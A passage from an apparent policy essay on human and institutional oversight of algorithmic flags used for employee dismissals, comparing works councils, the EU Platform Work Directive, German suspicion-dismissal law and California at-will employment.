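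Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case and approve or reject it. Private employers don't answer to voters, but some have works councils, which could play a similar role. German law already gives works councils a say over technology that can monitor employees. The Platform Work Directive requires an evaluation every two years with workers' representatives involved, which is a modest step in the same direction. Institutional oversight can also fail, for example if a works council sees only the vendor's accuracy figure.

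The law could require firms to test human oversight as well as have it. A firm could plant a few files with known answers among the flagged ones and see how many mistakes its supervisors caught. If they caught hardly any, the firm would have to change the review or stop using the flags for dismissals. None of the EU or California laws above clearly requires such a test.

Under ordinary employment law, courts can review the grounds for a dismissal without settling who made the decision. German courts allow an employer to dismiss someone on suspicion of misconduct only if the suspicion is strong and based on objective facts, and the employer must first try to clarify the matter and give the employee a chance to respond. A flag that is right 48.6% of the time would not meet that standard, whether a machine or a manager made the decision. Most private employers in California can dismiss people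 without giving a reason, so the meaning of "corroborate" will matter far more there.
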